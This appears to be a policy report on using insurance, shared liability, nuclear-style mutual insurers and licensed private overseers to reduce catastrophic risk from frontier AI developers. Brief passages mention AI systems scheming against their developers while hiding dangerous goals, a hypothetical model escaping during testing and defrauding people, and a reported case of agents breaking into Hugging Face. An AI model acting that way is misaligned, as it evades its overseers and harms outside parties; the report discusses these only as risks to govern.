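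By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. In 2004, one company's annual prices ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 more to buy but saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting the later savings.

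Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

| State | Insurance after 1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, tied to risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | Public, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
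| Indiana | Public, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better protection against rust by the end of 1998. But the fall was larger in Michigan than in Illinois, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites each year. Over eight years, that difference amounts to more than 3,000 leaks and about $400 million in clean-up costs. Roughly half of the extra improvement came from stations that stayed open. The rest came from closures, because the stations that closed in Michigan had been especially prone to leaks.

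Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. Owners with private insurance also had more reason to hide a leak, since reporting one could raise their premiums by 10 to 20 percent. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did so, because the federal penalty for not reporting was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test the ground before buying a station. They hoped researchers would repeat the study in nine other states that later closed their funds. The study is good evidence that premiums should depend on risk, but it did not compare insured owners with uninsured ones, so it cannot show how much compulsory insurance achieves by itself.

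### Abandoned oil wells

A 2001 Texas law required every driller to have a bond or similar financial guarantee, including companies that had previously been able to operate without one. When an oil well stops producing, its owner has to plug it to prevent methane leaks and groundwater pollution. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, and without a guarantee, a small driller could avoid the bill by going bankrupt.

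Drillers had to comply when they next renewed their yearly licences. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when the requirement would start to apply to them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this difference in timing to compare drillers already under the requirement with similar drillers not yet under it.

The requirement increased the share of drillers leaving the industry in the year they renewed by 5 or 6 percentage points, from the roughly 10 percent that would have left anyway. *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that small companies accounted for most of this increase. Among the smallest fifth of established drillers, 28 percent left in the year the requirement began, up from 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at 7 percent. The number of unplugged wells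 abandoned by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Small drillers that became subject to the requirement also cut their output by about 5 percent.

Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers also broke water-protection rules less often, while large drillers' behaviour hardly changed.

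Large drillers could already pay for the damage they might do, so the guarantee gave them little new reason to take care. The biggest AI developers could also pay for a $10 billion accident, but not for a $5 trillion one. A guarantee would therefore have to be enormous to change their incentives much.

Texas has since struggled with abandoned wells again. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow* reports more than 12,000 in April 2026, 37 percent more than a year earlier. Bonds are often too small. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of the 13 states studied, they did not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. Companies can also sell old wells to buyers with less money. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman's *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue, and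 that owners were less likely to plug a well after a sale. An AI law would have a similar weakness if it let a well-insured developer transfer a dangerous model to a small company with little insurance.

### When insurers do more good than harm

In a 2025 article, Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. If a company already took ideal care, insurance could only make it less careful. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably gain customers if AI insurance became compulsory, although it did not fund his research.

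Insurers can therefore contribute most where companies take too little care, which Trout thinks is especially common with rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Managers who expect to leave within a few years may ignore such disasters, but insurers have to plan for them because regulators make insurers hold capital against large losses. European insurers, for example, must hold enough to survive all but the worst year in two hundred.

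An insurer can also pay for research that no single customer would fund. In the earlier example, one insurer covering all five developers would have good reason to fund the $300 million discovery because it would save $500 million in claims. Car insurers have similarly jointly funded a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

Premiums alone would not stop developers from racing one another. Trout explains that an accurate premium only turns the expected cost of accidents into a regular bill, so a developer still gains as much by getting ahead. But an insurer that covered every developer would have no stake in which one won, and it could refuse to insure any that fell below a certain standard of safety.

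In the conditions Trout considers favourable, a few large developers would share one specialised insurer that covers catastrophes and is independent enough to refuse a customer. If several insurers competed, a developer could look for the one that scrutinised it least. The law would also make developers liable for these catastrophes without proof of carelessness. Under a negligence rule, an insurer would have no more reason than a developer to care about precautions beyond what a court would demand.

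*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of workplace injuries. After US laws made employers clearly liable in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to insurers.

Trout warns against a "broad, shallow and permissive" insurance requirement and prefers a "narrow, deep and restrictive" one that would apply to a few major developers and cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage those developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they owned together, as nuclear operators have done. It would also ban pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

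A law requiring insurance against any kind of harm might do little to reduce catastrophic risk. Suppose every AI business had to carry $10 million of such cover. Insurers would mostly handle claims over copyright and bad advice from chatbots. A catastrophe would cost them no more than $10 million per customer, so they would have little reason to hire experts on biological weapons. A company like Google could comply by insuring itself through a subsidiary, which would be unlikely to stop its parent from releasing a model.

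### The disappointing record of cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking (cyber insurance) is the example that most worries sceptics of AI insurance. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on its history to argue that liability insurers probably won't price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Trout wrote his 2026 article partly as a reply to them, but he accepts several of their criticisms.

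For years, cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires that customers filled in once a year. Software changed quickly and hackers adapted to new defences, so neither the answers nor past losses reliably predicted future attacks. Insurers also sometimes found it cheaper to limit liability than to improve security. After a break-in, some insurers provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, in case the findings became evidence of carelessness. This could save the insurer money in court, but it left the company less able to prevent the next attack.

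Cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on a few required defences, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but an insurer can profit by charging according to a customer's size and industry, and then the customer saves nothing by improving its security. He argues that even crude premiums would restrain AI developers, because they would pay more as they built and sold more. This is true, but such premiums would slow careful and careless developers equally.

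AI is changing at least as fast as computer security did. Insurers can test a model cheaply by trying to make it misbehave, but its developer may replace it within months. Trout expects AI insurers to face fewer intelligent opponents than cyber insurers do, except where AI systems scheme against their developers. That exception matters because a model that hides dangerous goals could cause the kind of catastrophe he wants insurance to cover. Terrorists and criminals who misuse models will also adapt to new safeguards.

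### Insurers retreat from AI

Until recently, many business policies did not mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI accidents they had never considered. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, describes how insurers began adding AI exclusions before 2026 policy renewals. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80 percent of these requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

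Some exclusions are very broad. The industry newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reports that the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote one for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI. This exclusion applies to policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

Other insurers see an opportunity, and Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes three new products. Munich Re sells warranties on how well AI systems perform. Armilla requires continuing checks on the quality of its customers' models, and Testudo covers businesses against lawsuits over harms such as copyright infringement and injury. These products deal mainly with ordinary failures. Insurers also worry that one flaw could lead to thousands of claims at once, because so many businesses rely on the same few models.

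The largest developers have trouble buying enough insurance even for ordinary lawsuits. Trout writes that insurers have been reluctant to cover the multibillion-dollar claims against OpenAI and Anthropic, which concern harms much smaller than those of a catastrophe. If a government made catastrophe insurance compulsory today, developers might be unable to find any. He suggests that if developers did not voluntarily form a mutual insurer, the government could require insurers to offer cover through a shared company.

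In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) is more concerned about businesses that want to use AI. He proposes government interventions to build a strong insurance market and so speed up AI adoption. This aim can conflict with reducing catastrophic risk. If the government paid half of every premium, for example, more companies would buy insurance. But the $50 million discount in the earlier example would be worth only $25 million to the developer, so it would no longer spend $30 million on the precaution.

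### Estimating the cost of imaginary disasters

Insurers have refused to cover a new risk before. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Construction projects stalled because lenders required the insurance. In 2002, Congress created a programme under which insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold.

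Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to copy one part of this programme for AI: an annual exercise in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers in the market must take part, and at least 90 percent respond. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

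Disaster scenarios for AI might include a financial collapse or an attack on the electricity grid. Carpenter and colleagues think that describing such disasters would help governments find ways to prevent them, even if the damage estimates were rough. They accept that the damage from an AI catastrophe would be much harder to estimate than that from a bomb or a plane crash, because the catastrophe could spread around the world and set off others. But they argue that insurers already know how to estimate many of the results, such as the cost of a cyberattack, whether or not AI caused them, and terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001.

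Estimating the damage from an AI disaster would be cheap and probably useful, but an insurer also needs to know how likely the disaster is. Suppose every insurer agreed that a certain AI disaster would cost $100 billion. A fair premium would be $100 million if the chance was 1 in 1,000, but only $1 million if it was 1 in 100,000. Damage estimates would help a government decide how much insurance to require. They would not show which developers were safer, so insurers could not use them alone to set premiums that rewarded precautions.

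### Losses too large for any insurer

Insurers could not pay for the largest catastrophes either. In one simulation, a terrorist attack on nuclear power plants cost more than $240 billion, while commercial insurers would cover roughly $20 billion at most for an AI developer. Investors could add some money through catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose their value if a specified disaster happens, but investors are very unlikely to supply trillions of dollars.

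A limit on cover also limits how much a lower premium can reward a developer for reducing risk. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage and must buy $20 billion of insurance. A fair premium would be $200 million. Halving the chance of disaster would reduce the premium by $100 million and society's expected loss by $25 billion. It would also save the developer's owners an expected $4 billion of their own wealth, so the discount would add very little to their existing incentive. For a company this large, the insurer's inspections and its power to refuse cover would matter much more than its prices.

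A government could promise to pay for losses above the insurers' limit. To some extent it already does so implicitly, because the public would expect it to help the victims of a catastrophe and perhaps to rescue an important company. An explicit promise would at least let it charge developers for the risk, ideally through a fee equal to the expected damage. In the earlier model, a company worth $800 billion spent $2.1 billion on prevention and left $6.25 billion of expected damage. With this fee, that choice would cost it $8.35 billion. Spending $3.9 billion on prevention would reduce the fee to $1 billion and the total cost to $4.9 billion, so the company would choose the amount that was best for society.

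To set this fee, however, officials would have to distinguish a 0.125 percent chance of disaster from a 0.02 percent chance, which nobody can yet do for AI. Governments have struggled to price even familiar risks such as floods. Trout notes that the US guarantees for terrorism and nuclear accidents have charged essentially flat rates, and that the terrorism programme collects money only after an attack. He cites evidence that this programme has created more moral hazard among insurers than similar programmes in other rich countries. A flat-rate guarantee for AI would repeat the mistake of Michigan's fuel tank fund, with far larger losses.

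The US guarantees persuaded private insurers to take on more of the risk because they knew their losses were limited. A government could offer the same bargain to AI developers by guaranteeing the largest losses only if the developers insured the first $20 billion themselves. It would also need to be willing to withdraw the guarantee from a developer that neglected safety, and to stop that developer from operating without it.

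## Making companies answer for one another

The US nuclear industry has had a similar bargain since 1957. It now also requires the owners of every other large reactor in the country to help pay for the damage after a large accident at one plant, so each owner has a reason to care how the others run their plants. Several researchers want to give the same reason to AI developers, who currently owe nothing when a rival's model causes harm.

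### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, no insurer would cover a nuclear plant for anything close to the damage an accident might cause, and electricity companies did not want to build plants without that coverage. The Price-Anderson Act limited how much the owners could owe the public and required them to carry insurance.

Today, private insurers would pay first after a nuclear accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners must buy $500 million of cover for each site against harm outside the plant. They buy it from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies. The average premium was about $1.3 million a site in 2022, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*. Trout notes that the pool employs nuclear engineers and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find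 during inspections.

If the damage exceeded $500 million, the owners of all large reactors would share the rest equally, up to a limit. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts that limit at about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion altogether. Owners pay nothing towards this until an accident happens, and they could then pay in annual instalments. A surcharge of up to 5 percent could raise the limit to about $166 million a reactor, bringing the total, including the insurance, to about $16.3 billion.

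Beyond that, Congress would decide how to compensate the victims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as the third layer of insurance, but the act sets aside no money for this purpose.

The table shows what an accident at one plant would cost a company that owns 20 reactors elsewhere.

| Damage outside the plant | Private insurers pay | Owners pay per reactor | Company with 20 reactors pays | Left for Congress |
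|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $5.3 million | $105 million | nothing |
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $47 million | $947 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $166 million | $3.3 billion | $84 billion |

The owner of the damaged plant pays the same amount per reactor as everyone else, and a plant's safety record doesn't affect its share. An owner whose only reactor did $5 billion of damage would owe $47 million, while a careful company with 20 reactors would owe almost $1 billion. Like the flat-fee funds for leaking fuel tanks, the shared payments give an owner very little reason to improve its own plant. But the owner would also lose the reactor, which is usually worth far more than $47 million.

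### How reactor owners police one another

Congress added the shared payments in 1975, but reactor owners did not set up a body to check on one another until after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Reddy, in an essay on insurance and AI, writes that they did so partly because another owner's negligence could leave them with a bill. That may have contributed, but as Trout points out, owners had already faced that risk for four years without setting up such a body. Owners made no shared payments for Three Mile Island because private insurance covered all the claims, which came to about $71 million.

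A rough calculation suggests why the payments might not have worried owners much. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would require the maximum payment, though the real chance is probably lower. At today's limits, accidents at the other 94 reactors would cost an owner an average of $1.6 million a year for each reactor it owns. A large reactor can produce about $1 million worth of electricity in a day. Losing public support is a much bigger threat. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. Even one year without sales would cost the owner of a large reactor more than $300 million.

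Nuclear plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in late 1979. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies. The team watches operators at work, looks for weaknesses and compares the plant with the best in the industry. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (the best) to 5. In 2007, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member companies.

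INPO relies mainly on embarrassment. At a private annual meeting, chief executives see how each other's plants scored. An executive whose plant did badly must face colleagues who know that an accident there could close their own reactors. The ratings also bring safety problems to the attention of the person who controls the budget. Confidentiality probably encourages plant staff to speak openly to inspectors, but it keeps the public from learning which plants scored badly.

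Peer pressure does not always work. For years, INPO warned the Philadelphia Electric Company about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the two top executives soon left. Trout cites the case as evidence of INPO's power, but the executives left only after the commission had closed the plant.

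Insurance gives INPO further influence. Plant owners insure their plants against damage through their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring owners to carry insurance for cleaning up their own sites, now at least $1.06 billion per site. NEIL provides this cover at every licensed site, but only to INPO members, and it uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to insure and how much to charge. A bad inspection can raise a company's premiums, and a company that left INPO would have to find another insurer or risk losing its licence. Members also share NEIL's profits, so an accident at one plant leaves less for the rest.

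### Whether self-policing made reactors safer

US reactors became much more reliable after 1979. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. These shutdowns are a useful sign of trouble because they often begin with a broken part or an operator's mistake.

It is hard to know how much of this improvement was due to INPO. Every company with a nuclear plant joined it, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. In the same years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and stationed its own inspectors at the plants. Companies also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees credits the organization with transforming how companies ran their plants. His interviews are good evidence of how the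 peer pressure worked, but they cannot show how many accidents it prevented.

American Nuclear Insurers was already covering plants before the Three Mile Island accident. Trout also thinks this suggests that mutuals such as NEIL are better at preventing accidents than investor-owned insurers. One accident is weak evidence for that, especially since American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants too.

Both INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have missed serious dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had probably been growing for years. The commission had recently let the company delay an inspection of the lid by several weeks.

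Some of the best evidence on incentives at nuclear plants comes from changes in ownership. From the late 1990s, as some states introduced competition in electricity, about half of US reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power companies. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from customers, but an independent company lost money whenever a reactor stopped. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Catherine Hausman (2014) compared these reactors with those that had not changed hands, on measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. She found no sign that safety got worse, and some measures improved, even though the reactors produced more electricity.

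The study suggests that a stronger profit motive does not necessarily make a dangerous industry less safe. But INPO, NEIL and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised both groups of reactors, so the study cannot show what would have happened without them. It also measured fairly common problems, because meltdowns are too rare to compare. At a nuclear plant, the same maintenance often prevents both a costly shutdown and a dangerous accident. Safety and profit overlap less in this way for AI developers.

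The federal regulator also gives INPO's advice more force. Trout cites research arguing that self-policing lasts only while companies believe the government will step in if it fails. Without that threat, INPO could still embarrass a careless executive, but it would have less power over one who did not mind being embarrassed. The regulator and INPO work closely together. Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) shows the regulator's chair on stage with INPO's chief executive at INPO's November 2025 meeting of company heads.

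### Does limited liability subsidise danger?

Critics call the Price-Anderson Act a subsidy because it spares owners the cost of insuring against the largest accidents. It may also weaken their incentive to limit damage, since a precaution that reduces the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion saves them nothing under the act.

Economists disagree widely about the value of the subsidy. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year. In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation and reduced the figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000. The estimates depend heavily on the chance of an enormous accident, which nobody can measure well even after decades of experience with reactors.

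Trout and colleagues note that the system has earned the government a modest profit. This profit is not conclusive, because a company insuring houses against earthquakes would also make a profit in the years before an earthquake.

The limit weakens only some owners' incentives. A company worth $100 billion could pay much more than the act requires, so the limit gives it a reason to take less care. A company worth only $5 billion could not pay for a huge accident anyway, so in its case the act mostly helps victims, by making money available from other owners.

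In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) defends a limit on AI developers' liability on similar grounds. He would set it well above what developers could pay and make them insure the full amount. He argues that no one could afford the premiums without a limit. He also expects that raising the limit far above roughly $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful.

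A limit of $200 billion no longer meets his own condition, because some developers are worth much more. The company worth $800 billion in the earlier model spent $2.1 billion on prevention and left a 0.125 percent chance of disaster. If the law limited its liability to $200 billion and the company had nothing else to lose, it would spend $0.7 billion and leave a 0.5 percent chance, four times as high. This result depends on the invented prevention curve, which assumes that the extra $1.4 billion would buy useful precautions. If developers had already run out of useful precautions, the limit would do little harm. A government copying the nuclear law could avoid much of the problem by raising the limit as developers grew richer.

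### Three versions for AI

Trout's 2024 proposal is the closest to nuclear law. A frontier developer would be liable for events that caused a catastrophe, or easily could have, even if it had not been careless. Victims could sue only the developer, not a hospital or bank that used its model. This would make the risk simpler to insure but could make those businesses less careful. Trout thinks the developer can usually prevent such harm most cheaply, especially as AI systems come to act with less human direction.

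Each developer would pay premiums in advance, and the insurer would pay after an accident. Rivals would not have to contribute directly. Trout expects insurers to pool their money to cover such large risks, as they do for nuclear plants, and the pool would then inspect developers and fund safety research. Developers would have a direct reason to monitor one another only if they chose to form a mutual.

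Under Friedman's proposal, the developer responsible for a catastrophe would normally pay until it had nothing left, and the other frontier developers would then cover the remaining damage. He takes the idea from US state funds in which insurers pay the claims of a competitor that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on how much risk it posed, according to a formula that might use its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

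The proposal works by giving the rivals of the developer responsible a reason to intervene. It would not directly change how much care that developer had reason to take, because the developer would still lose everything it owned in a catastrophe and no more. In the earlier example, the company worth $800 billion could do $5 trillion of damage. Suppose it had four rivals that could each pay $500 billion. If the company raised its spending on prevention from $2.1 billion to the ideal $3.9 billion, it would be about $1 billion worse off, but the rivals' expected payments would fall by a total of $2.1 billion. Together, the rivals could pay the company to take more care and still save money. No rival would do this alone, because each would save only about $525 million.

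The rivals would also have to check that the company had done the work. Friedman suggests that they might sign agreements on safety practices and outside audits, or insure one another with lower premiums for safer members. He accepts that developers might take more risks if they expected others to pay, but argues that this would give their rivals more reason to watch them. That is true, but the rivals would also need some way to make a careless developer change its behavior. In the nuclear industry, INPO can put a company's insurance at risk, and the federal regulator can close its plant.

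Another weakness is that the formula for dividing the payments would, like a crude insurance premium, be based on a developer's size rather than how careful it is. The payments could also bankrupt careful companies. Nuclear law avoids this problem by limiting what each reactor's owner must pay.

The third proposal is a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist argue that a mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for research. All three work for a company that insures AI. They note that most lawsuits end without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual that paid a claim would want an investigation, because its other members might have the same fault.

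Members would pay premiums every year and elect the mutual's board. They would also share the cost of one another's accidents, since a large claim would use up money that the mutual might otherwise return to them. In his 2025 article, Trout suggests requiring each developer to have at least about $2 billion of cover, which is only 0.25 percent of the value of a company worth $800 billion. Commercial insurers, investors and the government could cover larger losses. Trout and colleagues also suggest that the government give insurers summary scores from classified tests of, for example, whether a model helps people build nuclear weapons.

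Under a negligence rule, a mutual could have reason to keep safety standards low, because a better method used by one member could make the rest look careless. Trout warns that a single insurer covering the whole industry might even oppose such a method. Strict liability would remove this motive.

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes that developers share the cost of smaller losses. Each developer would buy private insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would back insurance for the largest losses. Developers would probably learn of one another's mistakes sooner, because they would pay for them more often. But they would have less reason to prevent a rival's catastrophe, since the government would bear much of the cost.

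### Where AI resembles nuclear power

AI developers that shared losses would have much more reason than reactor operators to spend money checking on one another, because there are so few developers. More than 80 percent of AI deployments depend on models from three providers, according to Trout and colleagues. If five developers shared a loss equally, each would bear 20 percent of it, whereas each reactor bears about 1 percent of the shared payments after a nuclear accident. But a group of five might also find it easier to agree to ignore one another's faults.

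AI developers also share a reputation, and concern for a shared reputation is probably why reactor owners acted in 1979. But companies can protect that reputation by hiding problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out. Trout recounts that other reactor owners pressed the two companies to settle.

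*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes that industry groups have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. AI companies already have such a group, the Frontier Model Forum, although Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed creating a standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

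### Rivalry, secrecy and antitrust law

In 1979, most electricity companies had their own territories and regulated prices, so they lost little by helping one another. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and researchers. Shipowners and many of the largest US law firms do insure their rivals, and INPO has survived since electricity companies began to compete. But a safer way of running a reactor is rarely a trade secret that a competitor could use to win customers.

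An AI inspector would need to see trade secrets. An engineer from Anthropic who examined OpenAI's newest model could learn training methods worth billions of dollars. A mutual could employ permanent inspectors and bar them from working for a developer for a few years after they leave. Trout suggests borrowing engineers from the developers, as INPO borrows them from nuclear plants, which would bring in more expertise but make secrets harder to protect.

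Developers would also have to tell one another about their failures. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that current laws do not reliably ensure that anyone reports serious incidents or investigates them independently. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. A mutual could make reporting such incidents a condition of insurance and refuse to pay claims from members that had hidden them.

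US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement against the harm to competition, and Friedman thinks sincere agreements on safety practices and audits would probably be legal. An agreement to delay new models would be legally riskier, because customers would have to wait for better products. Developers might also have selfish reasons to demand more testing from a rival that was ahead of them.

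Compulsory insurance would make this problem worse if a mutual were the only seller. The developers on its board could shut a new competitor out of the market by refusing to insure it. Federal law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. Friedman suggests writing an antitrust exemption into the law, and Trout thinks a well-designed insurance requirement could protect cooperation on safety. Such an exemption could cover incident reports, testing methods and safety research, but not prices. A developer refused insurance could appeal to a government official with no stake in its rivals.

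### Developers outside the system

A US law would not reach some of the developers that could cause a catastrophe. The nuclear industry faced a similar problem in 1986, when the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union damaged the reputation of reactors everywhere. In 1989, operators from many countries, including the Soviet Union, founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to inspect one another's plants. This shows that peer review can work between rival countries, but owners of reactors abroad do not contribute to the shared payments under the Price-Anderson Act.

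A government could require foreign developers to join a mutual before selling AI services in its market. This would give the government little power over a developer that published its model's weights abroad for anyone to download, since that developer might have no local sales to lose. The mutual's members could still suffer from the public reaction to an accident with that model, but they would have no way to inspect the developer or make it pay.

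Published weights would be a problem for the mutual even if the developer were a member. A reactor's owner can shut it down when an inspector finds a fault, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and some of them may have removed its safeguards. The mutual would therefore have to judge the danger before publication, and might need to charge for the many years in which someone could misuse the model. If it charged too little, the other members would pay for harm they could no longer prevent.

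## Private overseers and who pays them

A mutual insurer's inspectors would work for the developers they inspect. Several researchers and legislators instead want governments to license private organizations to oversee AI developers. They hope these overseers would know more than officials and be stricter than the industry would be with itself. How strict the overseers are may depend on who chooses and pays them, and the same is true of the independent auditors that Illinois will require from 2028.

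### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark call their version "regulatory markets". The government decides what result it wants and licenses several private regulators. Every developer must buy oversight from one of them. The regulator writes the detailed rules, runs the tests and can fine clients that break the rules. Developers can switch regulators, so the regulators compete to meet the government's goal at the lowest cost. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a law would cover.

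The proposal's main example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts would license companies whose testing gave "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. At first the panel would have to decide case by case what counted as high confidence, but it could write more exact requirements as it saw more of the companies' work.

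Hadfield and Clark want to make up for officials' lack of technical knowledge without leaving the standards to industry committees, which would let unelected people decide how much risk the public must bear. In a regulatory market, governments would make that decision and private regulators would work out how to put it into practice. Developers would have to buy the regulators' tests, which would give investors a reason to fund better ones. A regulator could work in several countries, but each government would license only those that met its own goals.

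The government would still have to judge the regulators. With self-driving cars, it could compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients crashed too often. It could not do this with AI catastrophes, because every regulator would have a perfect record until the first disaster. Officials would have to judge the quality of the regulators' tests instead, which requires much of the expertise they had hoped the regulators would provide.

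The industry may also be too small for such a market. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government would find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies. That argument works well for companies that use AI to screen job applicants, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. A regulator with two clients would lose half its income if one left, so it would probably try hard to keep both happy. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition may fail with so few customers.

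### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who devised the $5 trillion cyberattack example, would make oversight voluntary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to certify developers and audit them every year. A developer that joined would be protected from tort lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, but would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully. Victims could still sue over the developer's own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during testing and defrauded people.

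Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks it would be just as unreasonable to make AI developers pay for whatever people do with machine intelligence.

This protection encourages developers to join, but it also removes a reason to be careful. In the earlier example, a month of extra testing cost $3 million and saved a liable developer $5 million on average. If the harm came from customers' misuse, a certified developer would save nothing by testing, so it would test only if its overseer required it. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Developers would then still have a reason to prevent the largest harms.

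He also expects developers to look for a lenient overseer. But if a badly supervised developer caused a major harm, the commission could revoke its overseer's licence. All the overseer's other clients would then lose their protection too, so developers would have a reason to avoid an overseer with careless clients. The commission might hesitate to use this power, though, because if three leading developers shared an overseer, revoking its licence would expose most of the American industry to lawsuits over one company's mistake.

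Connecticut plans to try a more modest version, a pilot of independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that certify whether AI models meet safety standards. The state's main AI law included such a pilot. Governor Ned Lamont signed that law on May 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). Legislators replaced its pilot with a similar one in a consumer protection bill, which became Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026).

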